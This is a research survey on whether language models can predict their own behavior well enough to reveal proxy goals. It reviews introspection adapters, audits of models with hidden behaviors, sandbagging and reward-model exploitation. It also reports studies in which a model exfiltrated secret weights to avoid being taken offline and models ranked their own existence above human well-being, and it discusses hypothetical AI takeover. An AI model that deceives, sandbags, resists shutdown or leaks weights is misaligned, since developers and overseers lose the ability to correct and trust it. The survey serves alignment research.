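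5. Attach the finished adapter to a new fine-tuned version of the base model and ask the same kind of question.

Because the copies share one adapter, the adapter can't just memorize a single answer. To describe each copy correctly, it has to use whatever differs between them.

The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, that had been trained not to admit to them. An AI agent questioned each model using one of several auditing tools, then made ten guesses about its behavior. With the introspection adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time. The next best tool reached 53%, and the best tool that examined the model's internals reached 44%. On its own, the adapter produced at least one correct report on 50 of the 56 models.

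These measures are lenient. A model can succeed with nine wrong guesses out of ten, and a reader who doesn't already know the answer may struggle to tell which guess is right. The grader also had instructions to count "I have issues with response length" as a match for a model that wrote overly long replies.

False reports are the main weakness. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that when a model has none of the behaviors used in training, the adapter tends to make it claim one of them anyway. They saw this with two models that another team had trained to sandbag (underperform on purpose). With the adapter attached, these models claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models without that behavior, so a single claim only about doubles the odds that a model sandbags. The details of the claims were also usually wrong, and copied the format of the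 sandbagging examples used to train the adapter.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, independently tested the method on seven planted behaviors in a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. The rate of correct reports ranged from 100% for some behaviors to 0% for others. When the adapter missed the real behavior, more than 95% of the reports described a wrong one, so a developer reading them would have had no warning that the method had failed.

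Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a separate adapter for each model under investigation. They compare the model's internal activity on its fine-tuning data with its activity on ordinary text, and treat the average difference as the signature of what it learned. They then train the adapter to keep that signature active while the model answers questions about itself. The method detected all seven behaviors and roughly halved the rate of false reports. It needs the original fine-tuning data, and Kutsyk and Zieliński were promoting their own method. Still, their results show how much a shared adapter's success depends on the target.

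Larger models seem to report their behavior more accurately with an adapter. In Shenoy and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3 models, the share of correct reports about behaviors the adapter was not trained on rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. Much simpler adapters also worked fairly well, which the researchers take as evidence that the adapter draws out information already in the model. They do not claim that this is introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

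### From planted behaviors to proxy goals

All of these methods have an advantage that a developer looking for a proxy goal would lack. Researchers who plant a behavior know the correct description because they chose the behavior before building data to demonstrate it. Even if the data never states the behavior, someone who read enough of it could usually work it out. But training that produces a proxy goal fits the intended goal equally well, so the same reader would reach the wrong answer.

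In the lottery experiment, Betley and colleagues wrote their questions so that the riskier option sometimes had the higher average payoff and sometimes the lower. If it had always had the higher one, the same answers would have fit both a taste for risk and a policy of maximizing average winnings, and copies trained with different random seeds might have learned different policies. Researchers could then check whether each copy's description of itself matched its choices on new lotteries where the two policies favor different options, but none of these studies ran that test.

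In the lotteries that measured the models' behavior, the riskier option always included the largest possible prize. The results therefore leave open whether a model that called itself "bold" liked risk or went for the biggest prize and ignored the odds.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic case in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They collected 213 fine-tuned models published by other people, mostly for purposes unrelated to safety auditing. They ran each model and its original version on 1,523 safety prompts, scored how far each response complied with a harmful request, and calculated how the scores changed in each of 13 categories. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer or riskier in a category. The adapters also worked on new models and on categories left out of training.

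This is good evidence that training can teach models to report side effects that nobody planted. But the correct answers came from running the models on prompts the researchers already had, and "riskier on requests about cybercrime" describes a change in behavior without giving the goal behind it. To train an adapter to report proxy goals in the same way, researchers would need many models whose proxy goals they had already identified.

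Another of Shenoy and colleagues' experiments comes closest to testing the adapter on a goal. It used a model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the automated systems that score responses during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned 52 such biases, all serving one hidden objective. It admitted to 2 of them without the adapter and 16 with it, including one it had picked up by generalization rather than direct training. But in answers to 100 questions, it never said that it was trying to get high scores from reward models.

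The adapter revealed many of the habits produced by a goal that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but not the goal itself. A proxy that no one had deliberately trained in would probably be harder to report. The adapter was trained on models with one behavior each, so training it on models in which a common motive underlies many habits might help.

Timing may be another obstacle. Introspection adapters mainly report what changed between a base model and its fine-tuned version, but a proxy goal could already be in the base model when the developer starts looking. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two planted behaviors. When they added the behavior after training the adapter, 22% and 26% of reports were correct, compared with 8% and 10% when the behavior had been in the base model all along. Even the lower figures were better than the 0% the models scored when questioned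 directly without an adapter.

### Leads and tests

A direct report can reveal a tendency that nobody thought to ask about. The scoring procedure for self-predictions starts from a list of candidate goals, so a developer who never considered approval-seeking wouldn't write a scenario about a proud user and a faulty spreadsheet. An adapter might still produce the report "I avoid telling confident users about their mistakes" in answer to a general question. Once someone has built the adapter, using it on many versions of a model also takes little extra work.

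Self-prediction is still easier to check, and it doesn't require the model to have a name for its goal. Predictions across many scenarios can also show how strong a tendency is, while the gambling models' self-ratings were a poor measure of strength.

A developer could combine the two kinds of question by collecting direct reports from an adapter, treating each one as a candidate proxy goal, and writing discriminating scenarios for it. A single adapter might handle both, since Shenoy and colleagues trained one version of theirs partly on questions about what a model would do with a specific prompt. Running the scenarios would filter out many of the false reports, though some tests would be wasted.

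## Does self-prediction hold in situations the model has not met?

A developer can run a set of discriminating scenarios to learn how accurate a model's predictions are in those scenarios. The developer has to assume that the accuracy carries over to scenarios nobody can run.

It matters whether self-predictions stay accurate in new situations, because a proxy goal and the intended goal lead to different choices only in situations unlike those of training. Suppose the CoinRun agent could talk, and before every training level it predicted that it would go to the coin. That prediction would have been right whenever the agent finished a level, whichever goal it had learned. Anyone who trusted that record after the coin moved would have wrongly expected the agent to turn back for it.

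The assumption also affects how much evidence each answer provides. In the earlier calculation about the assistant and the budget spreadsheet, ten answers favored the proxy goal by about 30 to 1, assuming the assistant's 75% accuracy held in new scenarios. If its accuracy there were 55%, the same answers would favor the proxy goal by less than 2 to 1.

A situation can be new to a model in different ways:

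- **A new item of a familiar type.** Another proud user brings the assistant another faulty spreadsheet.
- **A new type of situation.** The assistant runs a company's accounts through software tools and finds a mistake that its manager made.
- **A situation that changes the model as it unfolds.** After a long stretch of work for this manager, the assistant treats mistakes differently from how it did at the start.

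### From practice questions to new settings

Most published tests of self-prediction use new items. Binder and colleagues went a little further by testing models on new datasets, but every question was still about a property of one response.

Karvonen and colleagues tested a bigger change of setting. They trained models to predict how prompt edits would change the models' own behavior, reusing verified answers from their experiments on such edits. They then tested the models on questions with a planted hint, such as a suggested answer. The trained models did substantially better than the untrained one. They knew of no earlier case where training in this kind of self-explanation had generalized to a setting left out of training entirely. They don't claim that the models used introspection. A planted hint is a narrow kind of prompt edit, so generalizing to it may be much easier than generalizing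 from chat questions to weeks of work with tools.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) points out that standard training never rewards correct self-prediction, so models without extra training have had no practice at it. In one experiment, DeepSeek-R1 70B had to find the smallest change to a description of a house that would change its own answer about the price. With instructions to make explicit self-predictions while it reasoned, the share of its proposed changes that worked rose only from 21.44% to 23.34%.

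An outside observer also has to predict behavior in new settings. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) fits a statistical model to some of a language model's choices, then uses it to predict choices in a framing or subject area that wasn't used for fitting. More capable models behaved more coherently across settings, so the observer needed less information about each setting. This coherence should also help a model predict itself, but it gives developers less reason to ask for those predictions. Coherence doesn't rule out proxy goals, though, because the CoinRun agent also behaved coherently.

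### Models that do not know they are misaligned

*Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?*, a speculative online post, argues that a model may be unable to predict its own worst behavior. It calls an AI misaligned if it acts in a reasonably coherent, goal-directed way across contexts and behaves egregiously in some of them. Such an AI is unknowingly misaligned if it is less confident than its human overseers about its future egregious behavior and the goals behind it. For example, an AI might work as a helpful assistant until people hand over AI safety research to it, then try to take over. Before then, it might be unable to predict this, even though its overseers have discovered it through testing.

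The post treats knowing one's alignment as being able to predict one's behavior, so self-prediction measures that knowledge directly. A model is unknowingly misaligned if an observer can predict its behavior better than the model itself can in exactly the situations where it behaves worst.

The author suggests several ways a model could end up like this. It may not consider taking over until it meets an obvious opportunity, perhaps because developers removed stories about AI takeovers from its training data. It may change after reflecting on its values, or after learning how people have treated AIs. Someone may have given it a secret loyalty that only a password activates. Or it may behave badly in an exotic situation it has never thought about.

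Asking about a specific scenario would help with some of these more than others. A question that describes an opportunity to take over draws the model's attention to it, which may be all that was missing, but it may also give the model the idea of taking over. A question about the secret loyalty would have to contain the password, which the developer doesn't know. Reflection is harder still, because self-simulation needs the whole prompt in the question. A developer can write "suppose you have spent a month thinking about your values", but no question could include the month of thought that will change the model.

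The author argues that a model can scheme without knowing it is misaligned. A model that thinks it might have some long-term goal could reason that gaining power would be very useful if it does and have little downside if it doesn't. Its ignorance could also make it harder to catch, because a lie detector would not flag its sincere denials.

The author estimates how likely a misaligned AI is to be in this state by multiplying three guesses:

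| Condition | Guess |
| --- | --- |
| The AI cannot learn its values from privileged access to its internal states | 25% |
| It cannot work them out from its past behavior or by reasoning about future situations | 30% |
| It cannot discover them through experiments on itself, but humans can | 60% |
| All three | 4.5% |

The author calls these "very quick guesses", and the result is sensitive to them. The 25% looks low because most tests have found little self-knowledge in current models, and the author notes that the successes so far have often depended on training models to introspect. Changing it to 75% would raise the total to 13.5%. Weak introspection and weak reflection may also tend to occur together, which would raise the total further.

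The 4.5% counts only cases where people understand the model's goals better than the model does, so it also isn't the chance that self-prediction would fail. In those cases, people have the least need to ask. If neither the people nor the model understood its goals, its predictions would be just as bad, and nobody would know. A model answering a question in a fresh conversation can't run experiments on itself, so the relevant guesses for a developer using this method are the first two, which together give 7.5%.

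### Personas that the current one cannot inspect

One commenter found the argument much easier to believe without the assumption that a misaligned model is coherent across all contexts. The model's current persona might introspect well on its own state, but the model could shift into a great many misaligned personas, whose states the current persona may be unable to access or may find hard to reason about. The author agreed.

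This is a serious problem for self-simulation because the persona that answers the developer's question may not be the one that later acts. Research by Owain Evans suggests how such a shift could stay hidden. In one experiment, described in Qureshi's summary of an interview with Evans, a model trained on a mix of normal recipes and harmful seafood recipes generally behaved well but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even in an unrelated context.

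Suppose a developer asked this model what it would do in various situations. Any scenario set on a ship would contain the trigger, so the model might compute its bad response and predict it correctly. Scenarios set in an office would bring out only the well-behaved persona, which would correctly predict good behavior. The developer would discover the problem only by happening to write a scenario about the sea. Asking for specific predictions is better here than asking for a general description only if the question includes whatever causes the shift.

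A short description of a situation is unlikely to include a cause of behavior that builds up over a conversation. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites work by Anthropic suggesting that a model can become more harmful after repeated prompts that push it toward self-reflection or emotionally sensitive exchanges. The opening message of such a conversation might look harmless to the model making the prediction.

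Researchers can study a small version of this with the model's own reasoning. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes a test in which a model reads an ethical dilemma and, before reasoning about it, predicts how likely it is to choose each option after reasoning step by step. The model also gives its immediate judgment. Comparing the prediction with that judgment could show whether the model foresees a change of mind or just repeats its first reaction.

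### Predicting what training will do

A model could also predict how it would behave after further training. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows program trained models to answer questions like "If I were trained on examples like these, how would I respond to this other question?" This is close to the problem of goal misgeneralization, because a model with this practice might learn to predict which of two goals it would pick up from examples that fit both.

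The researchers prepared 100 small datasets, using 50 for practice and holding out the other 50. In the first experiment, each dataset contained slightly harmful advice on a different subject. They made each practice problem as follows:

1. Train a copy of the model on one subject, such as career advice.
2. Ask the copy a question about another subject, such as how much money to invest. It might now recommend putting everything into the stock market.
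3. Show the original model some of the career examples, ask it the same investment question, and train it to give the copy's answer.

The researchers paired the 50 practice datasets with one another, which gave 2,500 combinations. They rated how harmful the predicted and actual answers were from 0 to 100 and measured the typical gap between the two ratings.

With a model of 4 billion parameters, the trained predictor was more accurate than every baseline, including on held-out datasets. With 0.5 billion parameters, it did worse than a baseline that ignored which dataset the copy had learned from. This failure is not very informative, because the choice of dataset barely affected the behavior of such a small model, leaving very little to predict.

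The method also worked on preferences that were not explicitly connected, this time with a 14-billion-parameter model. But people could often have guessed the results. For instance, a model trained to say its dream job was being an artist might then say it handled stress with creative activities.

A developer worried about proxy goals needs predictions of behavior that people wouldn't guess, but the researchers had no such cases on which to test the predictor. They tried nine published examples of surprising generalization and built more datasets of their own, including some based on historical figures. None of their models, which had up to 14 billion parameters, generalized in ways people could not have foreseen. The researchers suspect the models were too small, because the published examples came from much larger ones.

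One of their examples suggests that predicting behavior in unfamiliar situations would be hard. They trained a model to call cities now in Poland or Russia by their former German names, then asked which country had suffered most from aggression and which was overly aggressive. The trained model named Poland and Germany, while the original had named Ukraine and Russia. A predictor trained on very different kinds of data predicted Belgium and Montenegro.

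None of the baselines was a different model given the same practice, so the results don't show whether the predictor had an advantage in predicting itself. General skill at predicting training may explain some of the results. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues asked five frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, how much various ideas would change the outcome of a training run. The models' predictions were useful but limited, and their quality varied widely between tasks.

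A prediction made before training is also limited because the network that training will produce doesn't exist yet. The model can use the training examples, but if two random starts would lead to different goals, it can't predict which one the developer will get.

### Forecasts of success

There is more evidence on whether models can predict their own success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut gave models from three families 1,140 Python programming tasks. Each model estimated its probability of solving each task and attempted the task in a separate run. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its forecast.

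Every model overestimated its success rate, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. The measure for these predictions is the probability that the model gave a higher forecast to a randomly chosen task it solved than to a randomly chosen task it failed, so guessing scores 0.5. Newer and more capable Claude models overestimated less and better predicted which tasks they would solve, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

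The researchers then tested whether experience would help. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, chosen so that the model had a 50% chance of succeeding at each. A success earned $1 and a failure lost $1. Although the models could see their earlier attempts and results, they all kept predicting a success rate above 50%. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 made much more money by the end, mostly because they accepted fewer contracts and only slightly because they got better at choosing which ones to accept.

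The models' decisions were also roughly rational given their stated forecasts. This supports the idea that the forecasts, though too optimistic, were real estimates that guided those decisions.

In the last experiment, ten models attempted 499 longer software tasks, with up to 70 tool calls for each. After every call, the model again estimated its chance of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Only four of the ten models could tell their successes from their failures significantly better after submitting an answer than after the first call. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with a task.

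Early in the work, the Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would eventually solve, so they became better at telling these tasks from the ones they would fail. Their confidence then rose slowly on the tasks they would fail as well, until they were worse at telling the two apart than at the start. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than the others. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may behave differently.

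Predicting success is harder than predicting a choice because a model has to estimate both what it will do and whether that will work. The assistant might predict with confidence that it would point out the double-counted refunds, but be unable to predict whether it could fix the formulas. So a model that is overconfident about its programming won't necessarily mispredict its choices.

A model could forecast its own success well without knowing anything about its goals, because some tasks are hard for almost any model and it could rely on judging difficulty. The experiments had no outside observer forecasting the same results, so they don't separate this general judgment from self-knowledge.

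The finding about long tasks does carry over. Most of these models did not predict better partway through a task, when they had more of the facts. Their optimism is also in the same direction as the flattering predictions that Blandfort and Pawar found.

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) includes a simpler test that asks models to write a multiple-choice question they would probably get wrong. Nearly all the models wrote factual questions whose answers they clearly knew.

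### A described dilemma and an enacted one

Reading even a complete description of a situation is different from being in it. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, measured how much this difference can matter. They gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, conflicts in which it could preserve an assigned goal only by doing something harmful. They kept each conflict the same but changed how the model encountered it.

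In one example, the goal is to avoid being taken offline for ten minutes, and the harmful action is to send secret model weights to an unauthorized outsider. The table shows how often the model chose the harmful action in this example and on average over 94 conflicts.

| How the model met the conflict | Weights example | 94 conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few-line summary, choose A or B | 84% | |
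| One-page story, choose A or B | under 0.1% | 37.5% |
| One-page story, state the next action | 10 of 10 | 47.8% |
| One-page story, make one tool call | 10 of 10 | 73.8% |
| Opened mailbox, harmful action named | 10 of 20 | 45.3% |
| Opened mailbox, harmful action not named | 7 of 20 | 25.4% |
| Unopened mailbox | 1 of 20 | 2.8% |

In the story version of the weights example, the model was almost certain to pick refusal when it had to answer with a letter. When asked for its next action in the same story, it sent the weights every time.

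The 2.8% in the last row is not clear evidence of good behavior, because in 84% of those runs the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it. To do either, it had to find the relevant messages and work out what they implied, and it usually did something else. Among the runs that ended in harm or refusal, about 18% ended in harm, compared with 59% when the prompt named the harmful action. Jaipersaud and Creager caution that the difference between 18% and 59% might not hold for other goals and harms.

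The researchers asked the model which outcome it preferred or what it would do next, but they never asked it to predict its behavior in the mailbox, so they had no forecast to compare with its actions there. The study therefore isn't evidence that the model would predict itself badly, but it does show that "What would you do in this dilemma?" may have no single correct answer. A developer who describes the conflict in a paragraph has already found the relevant facts for the model, and what the model does may depend on whether it finds them itself. A useful question would have to describe the tools, the unread messages and the form of the response, as well as the dilemma.

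Jaipersaud and Creager compared the few-line summaries with the stories, using lettered answers for both. The model leaned much further toward refusal in the stories, but the order of the conflicts was similar, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Answers about simple descriptions might therefore help a developer decide which situations to worry about, even if they poorly predict how often the model would misbehave.

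Other studies have found large differences between judging and acting. In *DelegationBench* (2026), models judged whether an AI agent should ask the user before taking a proposed action, then handled the same 48 scenarios themselves with tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favored asking in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of its own attempts with a question to the user. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 40.0% and 6.7%. Every model asked less often when it acted, although the two settings differed in several ways.

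Judging what an agent should do differs from predicting what it will do. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) uses the term "judgment-action gap" for the difference between how a model judges a situation as an observer and how it acts as an agent. A model with a large gap could still predict itself perfectly, just as a person can say "I should go to the gym, but I won't". But a model asked for a prediction may give its judgment instead, as the models in Blandfort and Pawar's tests seemed to do when they answered with a policy. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models to describe their typical behavior in everyday agent tasks, and their answers only partly matched what they did.

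*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that stated intentions predict behavior well when the model makes the prediction and then faces the scenario in the same conversation, but the model may only be staying consistent with words it can still see. This effect can be strong. In another experiment, Jaipersaud and Creager inserted an answer into the conversation as though the model had chosen it, then asked the model to act. The model usually acted on the inserted answer, whether or not it would have given that answer itself. It took the harmful action in 2,483 of 2,520 cases after an inserted choice of harm, and in 71 of 2,520 after an inserted refusal.

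### What would settle the question

Researchers could train many copies of one model on the same examples, changing only the random initialization. In every example, seeking the user's approval and solving the user's problem would lead to the same rewarded answer, and the researchers would not steer any copy toward either goal. The experiment works only if some copies learn each goal, so the researchers might have to try several pairs of goals.

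Each copy would then predict its choices in scenarios where the two goals diverge. These would include new spreadsheets, unfamiliar work with tools, and long tasks in which the conflict appears gradually. The researchers would record the predictions first, then run every scenario in full in a separate conversation. They would also collect predictions about each copy from the other copies and from an observer given the training examples and a record of that copy's behavior in familiar situations.

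Self-prediction would work where developers need it if the copies correctly predicted whether they would flatter users or solve the problem, and both groups did so more accurately than the observers in all three kinds of scenario. The method would fail even for a sincere model, however well it had scored on familiar questions, if every copy predicted that it would solve the problem, including the ones that then praised the spreadsheet and kept quiet about the refunds. Accuracy might also hold up for new spreadsheets but drop in the long tasks. Developers would then at least know how far from their tested scenarios they could trust an answer.

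## Would accurate self-prediction reveal a proxy goal?

Even if those experiments showed that a model could predict its own behavior better than any observer, including in unfamiliar situations, its developers would still have to infer its goal from those predictions.

### Which predictions bear on goals

When Llama predicts the second character of its own answer better than GPT-4o does, developers learn nothing about Llama's goals. A model that seeks approval and one that aims to solve problems might both continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". A prediction of "u" is equally likely under either goal, so it isn't evidence for one over the other, even if GPT-4o predicted less accurately.

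An advantage over an outside observer would be more informative in discriminating scenarios, where the two goals lead to different behavior. Suppose many copies of the assistant are trained on the same examples, every example fits both goals, and half of the copies learn to seek approval. An observer who has read all the training examples and the records of a copy's ordinary work can't tell which goal it learned, because both kinds of copy behave alike in ordinary work. The observer's best guess about what the copy will do with the proud user's faulty spreadsheet would be right half the time. If the copies themselves are right 90% of the time, their predictions must depend on something that differs between the two kinds, most likely whatever makes one kind flatter the user and the other point out the error.

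The size of the advantage also depends on how evenly training splits the copies. If 90% of them learned to seek approval, an observer who knew that figure could predict approval-seeking behavior every time and be right for 90% of the copies. Predictions based on perfect self-knowledge would be only 10 points more accurate. That difference would still matter to a developer who has one copy and wants to know whether it is an exception.

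An observer who had watched a copy of the model flatter five proud users would soon predict the model's behavior as well as the model does. The model's predictions would still be useful, because someone had to run those five scenarios first. To reveal a proxy goal, the model only needs to predict its behavior better than observers who haven't yet seen the proxy goal and the intended goal lead to different behavior.

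Even this kind of advantage shows only that the predictions depend on something specific to the copy. If a copy had learned to keep its replies short, it would leave out the refunds for that reason, and it might predict this correctly even if it wasn't seeking anyone's approval.

### Several goals fit the same choices

Any finite set of choices is consistent with more than one goal. If the assistant predicts that it will help with the colors and say nothing about the refunds, it might want approval, or it might do only what users literally ask. More scenarios can distinguish these two explanations.

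| Scenario | Solve the user's problem | Win the user's approval | Do only what the user asks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proud user asks about the colors | Mentions the error | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet |
| Worried user asks about the colors | Mentions the error | Mentions the error | Keeps quiet |
| Proud user asks whether the totals are right | Mentions the error | Keeps quiet | Mentions the error |

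Each goal now produces a different pattern. But three scenarios with two options each allow only eight patterns, and any number of goals could produce them. "Win the user's approval, except when more than a million dollars is at stake" produces the same pattern as ordinary approval-seeking. Developers would normally dismiss that goal as needlessly complicated, usually correctly, but the model that misbehaved only when a prompt mentioned the sea had learned something just as odd.

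Developers can tolerate some of this uncertainty, because if two goals lead to the same behavior in every situation the assistant will meet, it makes no practical difference which one it has. The danger is that two goals could lead to the same behavior in every situation developers asked about but different behavior in others. Self-prediction helps a little here because developers can ask about far more situations than they could test.

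*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) studied games in which one player decides how to divide money with another. Most models favored equal splits, which fits a dislike of inequality. The researchers used a standard economic model to estimate the strength of that dislike and found it greater than experiments typically find in people. But when they hid the social context of the game, the language models moved toward maximizing their own payoff. The equal splits may therefore reflect a habit of giving the expected answer in a game about fairness. The researchers needed the change of framing to distinguish this habit from a dislike of inequality, because the original choices fit both.

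### Habits with no goal behind them

The CoinRun agent may have nothing inside it that counts as a goal. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) examined this indirectly. The researchers trained an agent that, as in the original experiment, ran past the coin when the coin was moved, and they let it ask a better agent for help when it seemed uncertain. It mostly asked after it had reached the far right wall. It rarely asked when it passed the coin, even though the coin's position was the only thing that had changed.

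To see how much better the timing of these requests could be, the researchers used levels with the coin moved to train two programs to decide when the agent should get help. One program took the game screen as input, and the other took only the agent's internal representation of the screen. The first called for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second called for help 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It seemed to have learned to call for help near ledges, where the coin often lay.

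Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all, which would explain why the agent rarely asked for help when it passed the coin. That is reasonable, but the internal state could also represent the coin without the agent using that information. Training a simple classifier to detect the coin from the same internal state would be a more direct test.

The result suggests that nothing in the agent corresponds to the intended goal, "get the coin", but nobody looked for an internal representation of the proxy, the wall. The agent might represent the wall as a destination, or it might only have a habit of pressing right.

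A talking version of this agent could predict itself correctly in either case. If asked about a coin on a ledge behind it, the agent could ignore the coin and answer that it would run right, as it does in the game. It would give the same answer with the coin in front of it, above it or missing. A developer could conclude from those answers that the coin makes no difference to what the agent does, even though the agent has no concept of a coin to report on.

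To distinguish the habit from the goal, the developer would need another scenario, such as a level in which the only route to the wall first goes left. An agent that wants to reach the wall would take the detour, while one with a habit of going right would get stuck. The difference matters because an agent with a goal can find new ways to reach it. If the agent has only a habit, the developer may be able to learn everything about it from predictions about familiar-looking levels.

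Language models may represent what they value more fully than the CoinRun agent does. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict from a model's internal activity how much it valued an outcome. The probes were near chance on the smallest models, but on larger ones they were nearly as accurate as estimates made from the models' choices. However, an online post, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, points out that if a model prefers math problems, a successful probe might only be detecting that a task is a math problem. It proposes using the context to change the model's preferences. A probe that detects the type of task should then fail, while one that detects the model's evaluation should follow the new preferences.

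### Why not run the model?

Binder and colleagues concede that their tasks have no practical application, because anyone who wants to know what a model does in a hypothetical situation could run it there. The same is true of every prediction that researchers can check. The developer learns nothing from a correct prediction about the spreadsheet that a test conversation wouldn't have shown, and the test is more reliable.

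Running a model to see what it does can be dangerous or slow. It would be dangerous to test whether an agent would disable a hospital's alarms by giving it the real controls, and the agent may not treat a simulation as real. Other tests are safe but take a long time, such as a week of bookkeeping in which the manager's mistake turns up on the last day.

Developers could also use self-predictions to choose which tests to run. Suppose, using invented figures, that the assistant would hide an error in 100 of 10,000 possible scenarios. It correctly predicts this in 70 of those 100, and wrongly predicts it in 990 of the other 9,900. Testing the 1,060 scenarios in which it predicted hiding an error would find 70 real cases, while testing 1,060 scenarios chosen at random would find about 11. An outside model might choose tests equally well, so self-predictions would help only if the assistant predicts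 its own behavior better than that model does.

A big advantage of this use is that a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary test. A developer who relies on predictions about the hospital or the week of bookkeeping has no such protection against a wrong prediction. We also have the least evidence that self-predictions are accurate in these cases, because the situations are long, unfamiliar or hard to stage.

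The developer could instead ask the assistant which situations would show whether its goal is to win approval or to solve problems. It might suggest a user who asks for blunt criticism and then argues with every point. The developer wouldn't have to trust this suggestion, because they could test the scenario on reference models trained to have each goal and discard it if the models behave the same.

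Any capable model could make such suggestions. The assistant would have an advantage only if it could tell where its own behavior changes, and the evidence on that is discouraging. When researchers asked models to write questions they would get wrong, nearly all the models wrote questions they could easily answer.

### Who works out the goal?

A model could correctly predict every choice it makes and still be unable to state its goal. In a footnote, Binder and colleagues raise the possibility that models can predict their behavior in concrete scenarios but can't use introspection to state their more general objectives.

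An assistant might correctly predict in 200 conversations that it would flatter the user, then say that its goal is to solve users' problems. This would fit self-simulation, which gives a model one response at a time and not the pattern across many.

Someone else would then have to infer the goal from the 200 predictions. The developers could compare how well each candidate goal fits the predictions, but this would identify the right goal only if it is on their list. They could also show the predictions to another model and ask it to suggest goals that explain them.

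The developers could even show the predictions to the assistant. But it would be reading a record that anyone else could read, and in Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models were no better than other models at interpreting their own records. Any special knowledge the assistant has goes into making the predictions. Inferring a goal from them doesn't require that knowledge, so the developers should give the task to whoever does it best.

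### From choices to dispositions

Inferring a goal from a model's choices assumes that choices in one setting reflect a disposition that will affect its behavior in others. Researchers have tested this mostly by asking models what they prefer, which is not the same as asking what they would do. Their results still show how far a preference inferred in one setting extends to others.

The most ambitious attempt to infer values from choices is by Mazeika and colleagues. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a ceramic coffee mug" and "You stop an attempt to shut you down", and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked each question 20 times, half of them with the options in reverse order. By default they sampled about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen so that the following formula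 fitted the model's choices as well as possible:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Here Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities 0.5 apart and each has a spread of 0.5, the model should choose the one with the higher average about 76% of the time.

For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of the choices left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for the choices of a program that chose at random. The fit improved as models became more capable. Some of the resulting rankings were ones no developer would have wanted, such as some models valuing their own existence above human well-being.

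This is good evidence that forced choices can reveal an unintended pattern. Mazeika and colleagues also suggest that models are acquiring goals and values of their own. But their result is a ranking of outcomes, and a model could rank outcomes consistently whenever asked without ever acting on the ranking.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences act as incentives. They fitted utilities for seven models over outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write competition entries in the form of essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking, depending on the version. Three AI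 judges compared the entries from the two versions without knowing which was which.

The researchers also changed other parts of the prompt to check that the models could do better work and that the judges would notice. The last column of the table shows how many of the 28 combinations of model and task clearly improved.

| First prompt, compared with second | Win rate of the first | Clear improvements |
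| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome the model ranks high, compared with one it ranks low | 51.2% | 0 |
| Appeal to do well, compared with none | 76.8% | 25 |
| "You are a world-class" writer, compared with "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 |
| Harmful outcome, compared with none | 40.5% | |

Across 8,400 comparisons, the outcomes that models had consistently chosen made no detectable difference to their work. The interval around the 51.2% runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect is small compared with that of a simple appeal. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't change the result.

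The harmful outcomes did lower the quality of the work, but this isn't clear evidence of a preference, because the researchers picked causes that the models had probably been trained not to help.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in such choices aren't evidence of motives that affect behavior elsewhere. This is a serious problem for inferring goals from a utility ranking. It is less serious for the approval-seeking assistant, which may work very hard on the colors. Its proxy goal would show in what it chooses to say, whereas the experiment measured how well models wrote.

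A study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compared both kinds of behavior. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured how five unnamed frontier models ranked 72 possible donation recipients. Each model compared all 2,556 pairs of recipients five times. Each also ranked 36 of the recipients directly, and the two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

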